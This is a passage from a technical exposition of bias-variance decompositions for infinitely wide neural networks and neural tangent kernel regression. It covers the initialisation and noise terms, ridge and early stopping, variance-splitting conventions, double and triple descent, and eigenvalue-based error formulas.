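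### Small eigenvalues and the noise term

The noise term depends on the length of w, which can be large when K has small eigenvalues. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the orthonormal eigenvectors of K with eigenvalues λᵢ, and let cᵢ = vᵢ·k(x). Then

‖w‖² = Σᵢ cᵢ²/(λᵢ + δ)².

Without a ridge, an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue contributes a lot to the noise term unless cᵢ is also small. However, the sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ is at most k(x, x), so the noise term is at most σ²k(x, x)/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. This bound is weak when λ_min is tiny.

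Small eigenvalues arise when training inputs are close together. If the second training input in the example moves from 90° to 5°, the eigenvalues of K become 3.965, for the direction (1, 1), and 0.035, for (1, −1). The weights for the test input at 45° become −1.23 and 1.91. In effect, the predictor extrapolates the slope between two neighbouring labels by 40°, which magnifies any noise in their difference. The noise term rises from 0.062 to 0.515, and 96% of the new value comes from the small eigenvalue.

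The initialisation term rises only from 0.135 to 0.281. The starting function is continuous and takes nearly the same value at 0° and 5°, so its contributions through the two large weights of opposite sign mostly cancel. Label noise is independent at the two inputs, so it does not cancel in this way.

With large data sets, the smallest eigenvalues also cause numerical problems. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) found that the eigenvalues of several network kernels fall roughly as a power law on image data. For convolutional networks that average over image positions before the output, the smallest eigenvalues fell below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic with about 10,000 training images.

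### Ridge and early stopping

A ridge replaces 1/λᵢ² in the noise term by 1/(λᵢ + δ)², which matters most where λᵢ is small. With training inputs at 0° and 5°, a ridge of 0.1 cuts the noise term from 0.515 to 0.055. The noise term falls as δ grows, for any training inputs and any test input. The other two terms need not fall. With training inputs at 0° and 90° again, they behave as follows at the 45° test input:

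| Ridge δ | Each weight | Bias, target 1 | Bias, target x₁x₂ | Noise term | Initialisation term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.555 | 0.012 | 0.250 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| 0.25 | 0.501 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.051 | 0.250 | 0.030 | 0.225 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.626 | 0.250 | 0.002 | 0.713 |

As the ridge increases, the bias for the constant target first falls, because the ridgeless prediction overshoots, and then rises towards f*(x)² = 1. For the product target, the bias does not change, because the target is zero at both training inputs and any weighted sum of zeros is zero. The initialisation term rises towards q(x, x) = 1, because the ridge penalises movement away from the starting weights and a heavily penalised network keeps its starting function.

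A random starting function raises the error and also makes the best ridge smaller. For the constant target, the sum of all three terms is lowest at δ = 0.19, where it is 0.197. Without the starting function, the best ridge is 0.38 and the error is 0.048.

Early stopping fits the same formula. The derivation only needed weights that do not depend on the labels or on f₀, and after training for time t the weights are

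w = K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))k(x).

At t = 0 they are zero, so the noise term is zero, the bias is f*(x)² and the initialisation term is q(x, x). The noise term then grows throughout training, while the other two terms usually shrink, at least at first. The best stopping time balances the growth in the noise term against the changes in the other two.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, stopping at time t has the same effect as a ridge of λ/(e^(λt) − 1), which is close to 1/t when λt is small. In the example, stopping at t = 1 gives weights of 0.500 at the 45° test input, as does a ridge of 0.253. But the matching ridge for the other eigenvector, (1, −1), is 0.384, so no single ridge reproduces early stopping at every test input.

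Lee and colleagues (2020) found that the approximate match holds on real data. They compared kernel predictions at various ridges with those at various stopping times, and the two corresponded closely when the ridge was inversely proportional to the training time. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) also found a benefit from stopping early. It tracked the test loss of infinitely wide networks on Gaussian data over a very wide range of training times, and the networks with smaller initial weights overfitted late in training.

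### Why the initialisation term survives at infinite width

In a very wide network, the randomness of the starting weights averages out of the kernel but not the output. In the two-layer network, the m hidden units make independent contributions with random signs, so the typical size of their sum grows as √m. The prefactor √(2/m) cancels this growth, so for inputs of length 1 the starting output has variance 1 at every width.

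Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, split the variance of linearised networks into a part from the random starting function and parts that involve the random kernel of a finite network. The first part converges to the initialisation term above, and the others shrink as 1/m.

More training data can remove it, but perhaps only slowly. Suppose that the n training inputs and the test input are all at right angles to one another, as random inputs in a high-dimensional space nearly are. Under the two-layer kernel, every weight is then 1/(n + 2π − 1). If s is the sum of the weights, the noise term is σ²s²/n and the initialisation term is

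(1 + s²/n)(1 − 1/π) + (1 − s)²/π.

The initialisation term is 0.924 with one training example and 0.689 with 100. It cannot fall below 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.682 while the inputs remain orthogonal. With σ² = 0.1, the noise term has fallen to 0.0009 at 100 examples. Training has removed the overall level of f₀, which all inputs share and which accounts for about a third of the variance, but almost none of the part specific to the test input.

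Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, derived the general form of this expression as an approximation for deep networks, replacing the similarity of each pair of inputs with an average value. Its accuracy depends on the size of the initial weights. If they are large enough for gradients to grow from layer to layer, the formula predicts that the trained network is about as variable as the untrained one, which is consistent with the poor test performance of wide, shallow networks with such weights. If the initial weights are small and the network is deep, the formula predicts a very small variance. But the kernel matrix is then nearly singular, so the small differences between pairs of inputs that the approximation ignores can change the prediction considerably.

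The initialisation term does not depend on the labels, so one can compute it before collecting any. Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees*, used this to choose which inputs to label. Their method picks inputs that make an upper bound on the term small, without training a network. In the circle example, the initialisation term at the 45° test input would be 0.135 if the input at 90° were labelled, compared with 0.281 if the one at 5° were labelled instead. In their experiments, the bound correlated strongly with the measured spread of trained networks.

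### Comparison with a Bayesian posterior variance

The initialisation term resembles a formula from Gaussian process regression. If f* is a random draw from a Gaussian process with covariance k, and the labels have no noise, then the remaining uncertainty about f*(x) after seeing the labels is the posterior variance

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x).

In the circle example, the posterior variance is 2 − 1.426 = 0.574, compared with an initialisation term of 0.135. The initialisation term measures how much trained networks disagree with one another. The posterior variance measures how far their average prediction is likely to be from the truth if the truth is drawn from that process, and it equals the fixed-input bias averaged over such targets.

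The formulas coincide only in special cases. If training changes only the output weights, the kernel is q rather than k, and the initialisation term becomes q(x, x) − q(X, x)ᵀQ⁻¹q(X, x). This is the posterior variance for a Gaussian process with covariance q, and it equals 0.134 in the example. When training changes all the weights, Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that the spread of trained networks does not in general match the posterior of any probabilistic model. An exception is a network with an identity activation function and no bias terms, for which k and q are proportional.

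He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, traced the mismatch to variance missing from the starting function, because the kernel k includes contributions from all the layers but the starting function's covariance q includes only the output layer's. They proposed adding to each network a random function that has covariance k − q and stays fixed during training. In the example, this function adds 0.439 to the initialisation term, which brings it to exactly 0.574. The spread of an ensemble of such networks then estimates the posterior variance, which they proved is never smaller than the spread of ordinary networks.

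This makes the ensemble's uncertainty estimates more cautious, which can help with unfamiliar inputs. It also makes each single network less accurate.

### Removing the starting function

The simplest way to improve accuracy is to subtract f₀ throughout training, as in the previous section. This removes only the initialisation term, because the gradients, and hence the kernel, stay the same. In the circle example with target 1, the error falls from 0.209 to 0.073.

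Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues generalise this by subtracting f₀ and adding a chosen function g. The bias then becomes

(f*(x) − g(x) − w·(f*(X) − g(X)))²,

so a good guess g leaves less for the network to learn. They tested the idea on two artificial tasks whose targets shared the slow wave sin(x) but had different fast waves. Using the network trained on the first task as g lowered the test error on the second, especially with 20 or fewer training points. The method has a cost, because one has to store the starting weights and run the starting network for every prediction.

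The paired network from the previous section also keeps the original kernel, because each of its two copies contributes half of it. Two cheaper methods alter the kernel:

- Setting the output weights to zero makes f₀ zero, but it also makes the gradients of the hidden weights zero at the start. The two-layer kernel then loses the term uκ₀(u), and only κ₁ is left.
- Duplicating only the last hidden layer, with opposite output weights, works for two-layer networks. In deeper networks, a change to an earlier layer affects both duplicates equally and cancels. Zhang and colleagues proved that the contributions of these earlier layers to the kernel vanish.

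Zhang and colleagues tested the paired network on Boston house prices, with 400 training examples, 106 test examples and a hidden layer of 100,000 units. They started from large weights, which made f₀ large. The ordinary network's final predictions closely matched the paired network's predictions plus the leftover part of f₀. The paired network trained faster than the ordinary one and had a much lower test error. It also trained faster and generalised better on MNIST digits. The kernel approximation need not hold in the MNIST test, because the hidden layers had only 400 units and the loss was cross-entropy.

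Another remedy is to average several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The average of M networks behaves like one network whose starting function has covariance q/M, so the initialisation term is divided by M. In the example, ten networks would reduce it from 0.135 to 0.0135. The bias and noise terms do not fall, because all the networks share the same kernel and the same noisy labels.

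Lee and colleagues tried both remedies on CIFAR-10 in 2020. Subtracting f₀ made fully connected networks train faster and generalise better, and averaging raised their accuracy to that of the corresponding kernel predictor. This suggests that they had been less accurate than the kernel predictor mainly because of variance. Subtracting f₀ did little for convolutional networks that average over image positions. According to the infinite-width formula, the variance of those networks after training is already small relative to their variance before training.

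Theorists also often remove f₀ for convenience. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) and *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) both use paired initial weights that make the network's starting output exactly zero. Such results do not necessarily hold for networks with ordinary random initialization.

### A lower bound for ordinary random initialisation

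Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how much the starting function matters as the training set grows. They first show that a network that starts at f₀ and learns f* has exactly the same error, at every moment of training, as one that starts at zero and learns f* − f₀. Even if f* is very smooth, f* − f₀ is no smoother than f₀.

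The eigenvalues in the previous section show how rough f₀ is. Let the inputs be uniform on the d-dimensional sphere, the unit vectors with d + 1 coordinates. The eigenvalues of the NTK at degree k then fall as 1/k^(d+1), and those of q as 1/k^(d+3). There are about k^(d−1) independent spherical harmonics of degree k, and the squared coefficient of f₀ on each has an average equal to the eigenvalue of q. The expected squared norm of f₀ in the function space of the NTK is therefore of the order of

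Σₖ k^(d−1) × k^(−(d+3)) × k^(d+1) = Σₖ k^(d−3).

This is finite on the circle (d = 1) and infinite for every d ≥ 2, so in higher dimensions the starting function is too rough to belong to the space of functions that the kernel learns well.

The lower bound follows from this roughness. Chen and colleagues assume that

- the inputs are uniform on the d-dimensional sphere,
- the label noise has a constant positive variance,
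- the network is a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, wide enough for the given n, and trained by gradient flow on squared loss,
- the target is smoother than f₀, as measured by the kernel's eigenvalues,
- the training time grows without limit as n grows, but is otherwise free.

With high probability, the expected test error is then at least a constant times n^(−3/(d+3)). A nearly matching upper bound holds for a well-chosen stopping time, so the rate is essentially exact.

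A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose training fits all the harmonics up to degree k and none above it. The part of f₀ above degree k remains as error, with a mean square of about k^(−3). Each of the roughly kᵈ fitted harmonics adds about σ²/n of error from noise. The two errors balance when k is about n^(1/(d+3)), and both are then of order n^(−3/(d+3)).

For d = 10, the error falls as n^(−0.23), so halving it takes about 20 times as much data. If the network's output starts at zero and the target is in the kernel's function space, the corresponding upper bound falls as n^(−0.52), and halving it takes less than 4 times as much data. For d = 100, halving the error under ordinary initialisation would take about 20 billion times as much data. Averaging a fixed number of networks would not improve the rate, because it divides f₀ by a constant factor and leaves it just as rough.

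Chen and colleagues checked the prediction on artificial data with 5 and 10 input dimensions, using the best stopping time in each run. The error fell faster with n for networks that started at zero. They also estimated the smoothness of the target functions in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which were much smoother than f₀ would be in so many dimensions. If the kernel account were accurate for such data, random initialisation should increase the test error substantially.

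In practice, randomly initialised networks do well on these data sets, and Chen and colleagues conclude that NTK theory cannot fully explain their success. The argument has a gap because the lower bound assumes inputs spread evenly over the whole sphere. Images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the relevant dimension may be far below the number of pixels.

A second explanation is that ordinary training does not resemble gradient flow with a fixed kernel. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent, batches of 128 images and a low learning rate, all the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Test accuracy still ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the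 largest, and training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread. A standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation eliminated the spread and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

The size of the initial weights affects both the kernel and f₀, so this experiment does not isolate the initialisation term. It shows that a network can fit its training data and still depend heavily on its initial weights. Larger steps and weight decay remove that dependence, but they also move the network away from the conditions where the three-term formula holds.

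## Which sources of randomness count as variance

The three-term formula holds the training inputs fixed, so its variance term leaves out any variance from the draw of those inputs. If the labels have no noise and an infinitely wide network starts with zero output, the formula counts the whole error as fixed-input bias, even though different training inputs would produce a different predictor.

Even with a single training example, the split between bias and variance depends on whether the training input counts as random. Take the two-layer ReLU kernel Θ on the unit circle, a target that is constantly 1, and one training input at a uniformly random angle. The ridgeless prediction at a test input is Θ(u)/2, where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, so it is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are opposite. Over all angles, the prediction has mean 3/π² = 0.304 and variance 0.138,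 and its expected squared error is 0.622. If the training input is held fixed, the entire 0.622 is squared bias. If it counts as random, the squared bias is (1 − 0.304)² = 0.484 and the other 0.138 is variance, which averaging the predictions over many training sets would remove.

### Four ways to split the error

Let P be the random starting weights, X the training inputs, ε the label noise, and D the training set, X and ε together. P, X and ε are independent. All quantities below are averages over test inputs.

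The narrowest convention counts only the label noise ε as a source of variance. It computes the bias and variance over ε with P and X fixed, then averages both over P and X. Adlam and Pennington, in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), call this the semi-classical approach. The broadest convention averages the predictor over P, X and ε. The squared error of that average relative to the target is the *full bias* B, and everything else is variance.

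A third convention keeps the full bias and divides the variance by the law of total variance:

Var(f̂) = E_D[Var(f̂ | D)] + Var_D(E[f̂ | D]).

The total variance is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance over starting weights for a given training set, averaged over training sets. The second is the variance over training sets after averaging over starting weights. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, called them "variance due to optimization" and "variance due to sampling". They estimated both for networks with one hidden layer, training 100 networks at each width. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the optimisation variance fell with width once the networks could fit their training data, while the sampling variance rose slowly and levelled off. Bias and total variance both fell with width, contrary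 to the tradeoff Geman and colleagues had reported.

The names of the two terms can be misleading, because the law can condition on P instead of D. Suppose that P and D are independent fair coin flips with values 1 and −1, and that the prediction is their product, which has variance 1. The average prediction is zero whether we fix D and average over P or fix P and average over D. The law therefore attributes all the variance to optimisation when it conditions on D, and all of it to sampling when it conditions on P.

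The symmetric split of Adlam and Pennington gives this shared variance a term of its own:

V_P = Var(E[f̂ | P]),

V_D = Var(E[f̂ | D]),

V_PD = Var(f̂) − V_P − V_D.

In the coin example, V_P and V_D are zero and V_PD is 1. The interaction term V_PD can never be negative. If P′ and D′ are independent copies of P and D, it equals

V_PD = ¼E[f̂(P, D) + f̂(P′, D′) − f̂(P′, D) − f̂(P, D′)]².

It is therefore zero exactly when a change of starting weights shifts the prediction by the same amount for every training set.

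With three sources there are seven terms: V_P, V_X, V_ε, V_PX, V_Pε, V_Xε and V_PXε. For any group of sources, the variance of E[f̂ | group] is the sum of the terms that involve only members of that group. Adlam and Pennington prove that no other split satisfies this rule and treats all the sources alike. The other conventions are ways of adding up its terms:

| Convention | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
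| Label noise only | B + V_P + V_X + V_PX | V_ε + V_Pε + V_Xε + V_PXε |
| All randomness | B | All seven terms together |
| Total variance, conditioning on D | B | Optimisation: V_P + V_PX + V_Pε + V_PXε. Sampling: V_X + V_ε + V_Xε |
| Total variance, conditioning on P | B | Optimisation: V_P. Sampling: the other six terms |
| Symmetric | B | Seven separate terms |

The three terms of the previous section also fit this scheme. At infinite width, the kernel does not depend on P, and the noise and the starting function contribute separately to the prediction. Averaged over training inputs, the fixed-input bias is therefore B + V_X, the noise term is V_ε + V_Xε, and the initialisation term is V_P + V_PX. In the example with one training input, V_X is the 0.138 included in the averaged fixed-input bias.

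### A model with an interpolation threshold

The choice of convention matters most near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data. Adlam and Pennington compute every term for a *random-feature model*, a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values. Training changes only the m output weights, which start at zero, so the threshold is at m = n. P now affects the prediction through the kernel, which depends on the m random hidden units.

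The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the target is a random linear function with variance 1. The number of examples n, the width m and the input dimension d all go to infinity with fixed ratios. Assuming a linear target loses little generality, because in this limit the model can learn only the linear part of a target, and the nonlinear part acts as additional label noise.

Without a ridge, their formulas simplify considerably. Write the full bias as B = b². Then b solves

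min(m, n)/d = (r − 1)/b + (2 − r) − b,

where r depends on the activation function. It is the average of φ(g)² divided by the square of the average of gφ(g), for an activation function φ and a standard Gaussian g. It equals 1 for a linear activation and is larger for any other. The right side falls as b rises, so b falls as the network widens up to m = n and stays constant after that. This is their result that the full bias never increases with width.

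The total error is

b + (b + σ²)·m/(n − m) for m < n,

E_∞ + (b + σ²)·n/(m − n) for m > n,

where E_∞ is the error at infinite width. Both expressions diverge at m = n, even if σ² is zero, provided that b is positive. Below the threshold, b is the share of the target's variance that m random features cannot express even with unlimited data. To the least-squares fit, this share looks like label noise. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, give the same explanation of the peak: near m = n the model overfits both the real noise and this "deterministic noise", and a wider model spreads them over more features, where they largely average out.

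The table gives the values of the formulas for n = 2d, σ² = 0.2 and a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, for which r = 2 − 2/π. The terms V_ε and V_Pε are zero in this model.

| Width m/n | B | V_P | V_X | V_PX | V_Xε | V_PXε | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.456 | 0.219 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.967 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.247 | 0.036 | 0.412 | 0.036 | 0.164 | 1.096 |
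| 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.190 | 0.025 | 2.279 | 0.077 | 1.723 | 4.360 |
| 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 2.129 | 0.085 | 2.000 | 4.442 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.073 | 0.022 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.207 |
| Infinite | 0.052 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.159 |

The rise to a peak at m = n and the fall beyond it are known as *double descent*, because the error of a suitably chosen model falls, rises and then falls again as the width grows. With these settings the first fall is slight, from 1 at very small widths to about 0.97, and ends just before the table's first row. Only V_PX and V_PXε diverge there at m = n. Label noise raises the peak through V_PXε, but V_PX produces a peak even without label noise.

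### What each convention identifies as the cause

Under the label-noise convention, the bias is 2.357 and the variance is 2.085 at m = 1.1n. This bias diverges at the threshold because it includes V_PX. At m = n/4 it is 0.900, so a reader who takes bias to mean that the model is too rigid would conclude that a network with 1.1n features is more rigid than one with n/4. The full bias instead falls from 0.456 at m = n/4 to 0.052 at m = 1.1n.

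The law of total variance puts the peak into the variance, but how it divides that variance between optimisation and sampling depends on the order of conditioning. If we condition on the training set, optimisation accounts for 4.283 of the variance at m = 1.1n and sampling for 0.107. If we condition on the starting weights, sampling accounts for 4.236 and optimisation for 0.154. Both calculations are correct, but each assigns the two large interaction terms to a different source.

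The first order reproduces what Neal and colleagues saw in trained networks. In the table, the sampling variance V_X + V_Xε rises from 0.037 at m = n/4 to 0.107 at the threshold and then stays there, while the optimisation variance falls towards zero beyond the threshold.

d'Ascoli and colleagues studied nearly the same model and removed the sources one at a time, starting with label noise, then the random features, then the training inputs. Their noise variance is V_ε + V_Pε + V_Xε + V_PXε, their initialisation variance is V_P + V_PX, and their sampling variance is V_X. They concluded that noise and initialisation cause the whole peak. Adlam and Pennington object that averaging over starting weights removes the divergence of this noise variance, and averaging over training sets removes that of this initialisation variance. On their account the peak has no single source. It requires both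 a random training set and random features.

Lin and Dobriban (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *What Causes the Test Error?*. They used different mathematical tools to apply the symmetric split to a linear two-layer network with random orthogonal hidden weights. The interaction between training inputs and initialisation again dominated the variance near the threshold. Both results assume inputs with no preferred direction, but *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) extends the split to structured inputs.

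### Averaging over starting weights and training sets

The interpretation of the interaction terms leads to a testable prediction. Suppose that we draw k_P sets of starting weights and k_D independent training sets, train a model on every combination, and average all the predictions. The full bias does not change. The variance terms shrink as follows:

- V_P is divided by k_P.
- V_X, V_ε and V_Xε are divided by k_D.
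- V_PX, V_Pε and V_PXε are divided by k_P·k_D.

These rules follow from the definitions alone, so they hold for any predictor, and either kind of averaging should flatten the peak. At m = 1.1n in the table, averaging over ten sets of starting weights lowers the error from 4.442 to 0.587, and averaging over ten training sets lowers it to 0.630.

Adlam and Pennington checked this in simulations with 16,384 training examples, 8,192 input dimensions, a tanh activation and a tiny ridge. The peak shrank as either k_P or k_D grew, and the measured errors matched the theory. For a fixed product k_P·k_D, the best ratio k_D/k_P is (V_X + V_ε + V_Xε)/V_P. In the table this ratio is 0.17 at m = n/4 and 8.4 at m = 10n, so narrow models benefit more from additional draws of the starting weights and wide ones from additional training sets.

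The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first method, because ten independent training sets contain ten times as much data. In practice, *bagging* resamples one training set. The resampled sets are not independent, so the rules for k_D do not apply exactly. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) cites several experiments in which bagging made ensembles of large networks worse.

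Dern and colleagues also proved what averaging over starting weights achieves in the limit. For a fixed training set, more features than examples and no ridge, the average over infinitely many random-feature models is exactly the infinite-width kernel predictor. Their proof does not need Gaussian features, though it requires that the features almost surely have full rank. This excludes the exact ReLU but allows arbitrarily close approximations to it. The variance over starting weights is then the expected squared distance between a finite model's prediction and the infinite-width one. If the features are Gaussian, it equals

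(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x))·yᵀK⁻¹y/(m − n − 1).

The formula shows the peak for a single training set. The first two factors depend on the data but not on the width, and the last grows without limit as m decreases towards n.

Dern and colleagues argue that an ensemble performs about as well as a single wider model with the same total number of features. They found this both for random-feature models with 200 features and 12 training examples and for neural networks. For m > n, an ensemble of M models of width m has an excess error over E_∞ of (b + σ²)·n/(M(m − n)), compared with (b + σ²)·n/(Mm − n) for one model of width Mm. The two errors are therefore close when m is much larger than n, but can differ substantially when m is only slightly larger than n. With two models of width 10n, the errors are 0.183 for the ensemble and 0.182 for the single model. But ten models of width 1.1n have an error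 of 0.587 when averaged, compared with 0.202 for one model of width 11n.

Below the threshold, ensembling can work better than widening the model. Averaging two models of width n/2 lowers the error from 1.096 to 0.684, whereas doubling the width to n puts the model at the error peak. In their own calculations, d'Ascoli and colleagues also found a region where ensembling works better.

They also tested the account on five-layer neural networks, trained on a simplified CIFAR-10 task with two classes and ten input features. They scaled up the output to make training lazy. The test error of single networks peaked at about 30 units per layer. The average of 20 networks had a roughly constant error beyond that width, as the theory predicts if only the terms that involve P change there. With a smaller output scale, the average instead had its lowest error near the threshold and got worse as the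 width increased. The random-feature account therefore describes the lazy networks but does not fully describe those whose features change more in training.

### Several peaks for neural tangent kernel regression

The definitions and averaging rules apply unchanged to the NTK, but the location and height of the peak differ. A one-hidden-layer network of width m has m(d + 1) parameters, rather than m, when all its weights are trained. The threshold for fitting n examples is therefore at a width of about n/(d + 1), far below m = n.

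*The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* considers regression with the empirical NTK at initialization, which is the sum of a hidden-weight part and an output-weight part. For input dimension d, width m and n training points, the hidden-weight part of the kernel matrix has rank at most dm, and the output-weight part has rank at most m. The first can reach full rank only once m is about n/d, and the second only once m is about n. The paper predicts unusual behaviour at both widths.

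Simulations with 24,000 examples and 3,000 input dimensions showed both transitions. The test error had a sharp peak near width 8, where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and a smaller bump near width 24,000. This pattern is called *triple descent* because the error falls three times. The error was often lowest at infinite width, but an intermediate width did best with 6,000 input dimensions, strong label noise and a specially chosen activation function.

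The bump at m = n stays finite because of the hidden-weight part of the kernel. In the limit of large n, m and d, this part behaves like a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity matrix. The identity term acts as a ridge, which keeps the kernel matrix from becoming nearly singular when the output-weight part has just reached full rank. Smaller initial output weights shrink this ridge, and the bump grows until it resembles the sharp peak of the random-feature model.

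Adlam and Pennington extend their symmetric split to this setting. With the initial output removed, no term diverges near m = n, but V_P, V_PX and V_PXε all peak slightly before that point. V_P did not diverge in the random-feature model either. Averaging over training sets does not remove V_P, so bagging would leave its peak in place and make it easier to see by removing the other variance terms.

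Their formulas do not cover the first peak, where n is proportional to dm. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, derived the distribution of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues there, for random inputs and activation functions smoother than the ReLU. The output-weight part of the kernel has a rank of only about √n at this scale, so it does not affect the overall distribution. The test error also depends on how the target lines up with the eigenvectors, so the eigenvalue distribution alone is not enough to split the error into bias and variance terms at this peak.

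Kernel regression with a finite network's initial NTK is not the same as training the network. Near both peaks, the width is too small relative to n to guarantee that the kernel stays constant during training. The 2020 paper therefore also reports the test error of ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on 6,000 examples. This error had a peak and a bump at widths similar to those for kernel regression, but its values differed noticeably except at large widths.

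At infinite width with zero starting output, every term that involves P vanishes, and both peaks in width disappear with them. Only B, V_X, V_ε and V_Xε remain, though the error can still have peaks as the number of examples changes.

### The case for each convention

The label-noise convention measures only one thing, but exactly, which is how much the predictions would change if we measured the labels again at the same inputs. It needs only one set of training inputs and no knowledge of their distribution. d'Ascoli and colleagues accept it for a model whose random features are given, and object only when the features stand for a network's random initialization. Its weakness is that the bias includes errors that averaging could remove. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that holding inputs fixed tends to give a larger bias and a smaller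 variance.

Curth connects this convention to the late discovery of double descent. Statisticians traditionally held the training inputs fixed and measured the error at those same inputs. All predictors that fit their labels exactly have the same error there, so a second descent is impossible. The label-noise split of the error at new inputs avoids this problem, but it still treats the training inputs as fixed.

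The full bias is the better measure of a method's systematic error, because averaging over training sets or starting weights does not remove it. It is harder to estimate, because a researcher usually has only one training set. Neal and colleagues estimated bias and total variance by resampling a single data set, which only approximates drawing new training sets.

The law of total variance is useful for choosing remedies, though it identifies causes poorly. The "variance due to optimization" of Neal and colleagues, V_P + V_PX + V_Pε + V_PXε, is the variance that an infinite ensemble on the same training set would remove. Retraining with different seeds gives an estimate of it for a given training set. Conditioning on P instead gives the variance that averaging over unlimited training sets would remove with the starting weights held fixed. The two amounts overlap in the interaction terms, so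 they can add up to more than the total variance. At m = 1.1n they are 4.283 and 4.236, out of a total of 4.390.

The symmetric split makes this overlap explicit and is the safest basis for claims about causes. Estimating it requires training networks from many initializations on each of many training sets. If V_PX dominates, most of the variance comes from the interaction between the data and the initialization and can't be attributed to either alone.

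## Bias and variance computed from the kernel's eigenvalues

If an infinitely wide network starts with zero output, only the training inputs and the label noise make its predictions random. The three-term formula accounts for the label noise, but it depends on the kernel matrix of one particular training set. If we also average over training sets, the full bias and the variance depend, to a good approximation, only on the number of examples n, the ridge δ, the label noise variance σ², the kernel eigenvalues λᵢ and the target's coefficients vᵢ on the eigenfunctions φᵢ.

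### The formulas

The first step is to find the *effective ridge* κ, the positive solution of

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

The right side falls as κ grows, so κ is unique, and it falls as n grows. The *learnability* of the eigenfunction φᵢ is

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

This is the fraction of the coefficient vᵢ that the average predictor recovers. It is close to 1 when λᵢ is much larger than κ, equal to 1/2 when λᵢ = κ, and close to 0 when λᵢ is much smaller. The average predictor misses a fraction 1 − Lᵢ of each coefficient, so the full bias is

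B = Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ².

The variance also involves the *overfitting coefficient*

E0 = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

which is at least 1. The variance over training sets is

(E0 − 1)(B + σ²).

Simon and colleagues give the formulas in this form, apart from the extra σ² that comes from their noisy test labels.

Adding the bias and the variance gives the expected test error

E0·B + (E0 − 1)σ².

This expression also gives the bias-variance split for fixed training inputs. Without label noise, the whole error is fixed-input bias, so this bias averages E0·B over training inputs. Label noise accounts for the rest of the error, (E0 − 1)σ². The two splits have the same total and differ only in that the fixed-input split counts (E0 − 1)B, the variance V_X from the choice of training inputs, as bias.

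More data always lowers B, because every learnability rises as κ falls. The variance can rise with n, because E0 can.

### The eigenvalues of a network's kernel on the circle

For the two-layer ReLU kernel Θ and inputs uniform on the unit circle, the eigenvalues have a closed form. The constant function has eigenvalue 6/π², and the two waves with one cycle have eigenvalue 1/2. For an even number m of cycles, the eigenvalue is

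2(m² + 3)/(π²(m² − 1)²),

and for odd m above 1 it is zero. With these eigenvalues and no ridge, κ is 1.557 for one training example and 0.0087 for ten.

| Cycles | Eigenvalue | Learnability, n = 1 | Learnability, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 0.281 | 0.986 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.092 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.011 | 0.663 |
| 6 | 0.0065 | 0.004 | 0.426 |
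| 8 | 0.0034 | 0.002 | 0.282 |

With ten examples, κ lies between the eigenvalues for four and six cycles, so the predictor recovers most of each slower wave it can learn and less than half of each faster one. It never learns a wave with three cycles. If the target contains such a wave, its squared coefficient stays in B for every n and raises the variance exactly as label noise would.

For n = 1 and a target that is constantly 1, the previous section found an exact squared bias of 0.484 and an exact variance of 0.138. The formulas are meant for many examples, but they still give 0.517 and 0.141, which are only about 7% and 2% too high.

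A few examples can be worse than none. Simon and colleagues expand the test error around n = 0 and find that, without label noise, the first examples increase it for a target φᵢ whenever

λᵢ < Σⱼ λⱼ²/(2(Σⱼ λⱼ + δ)).

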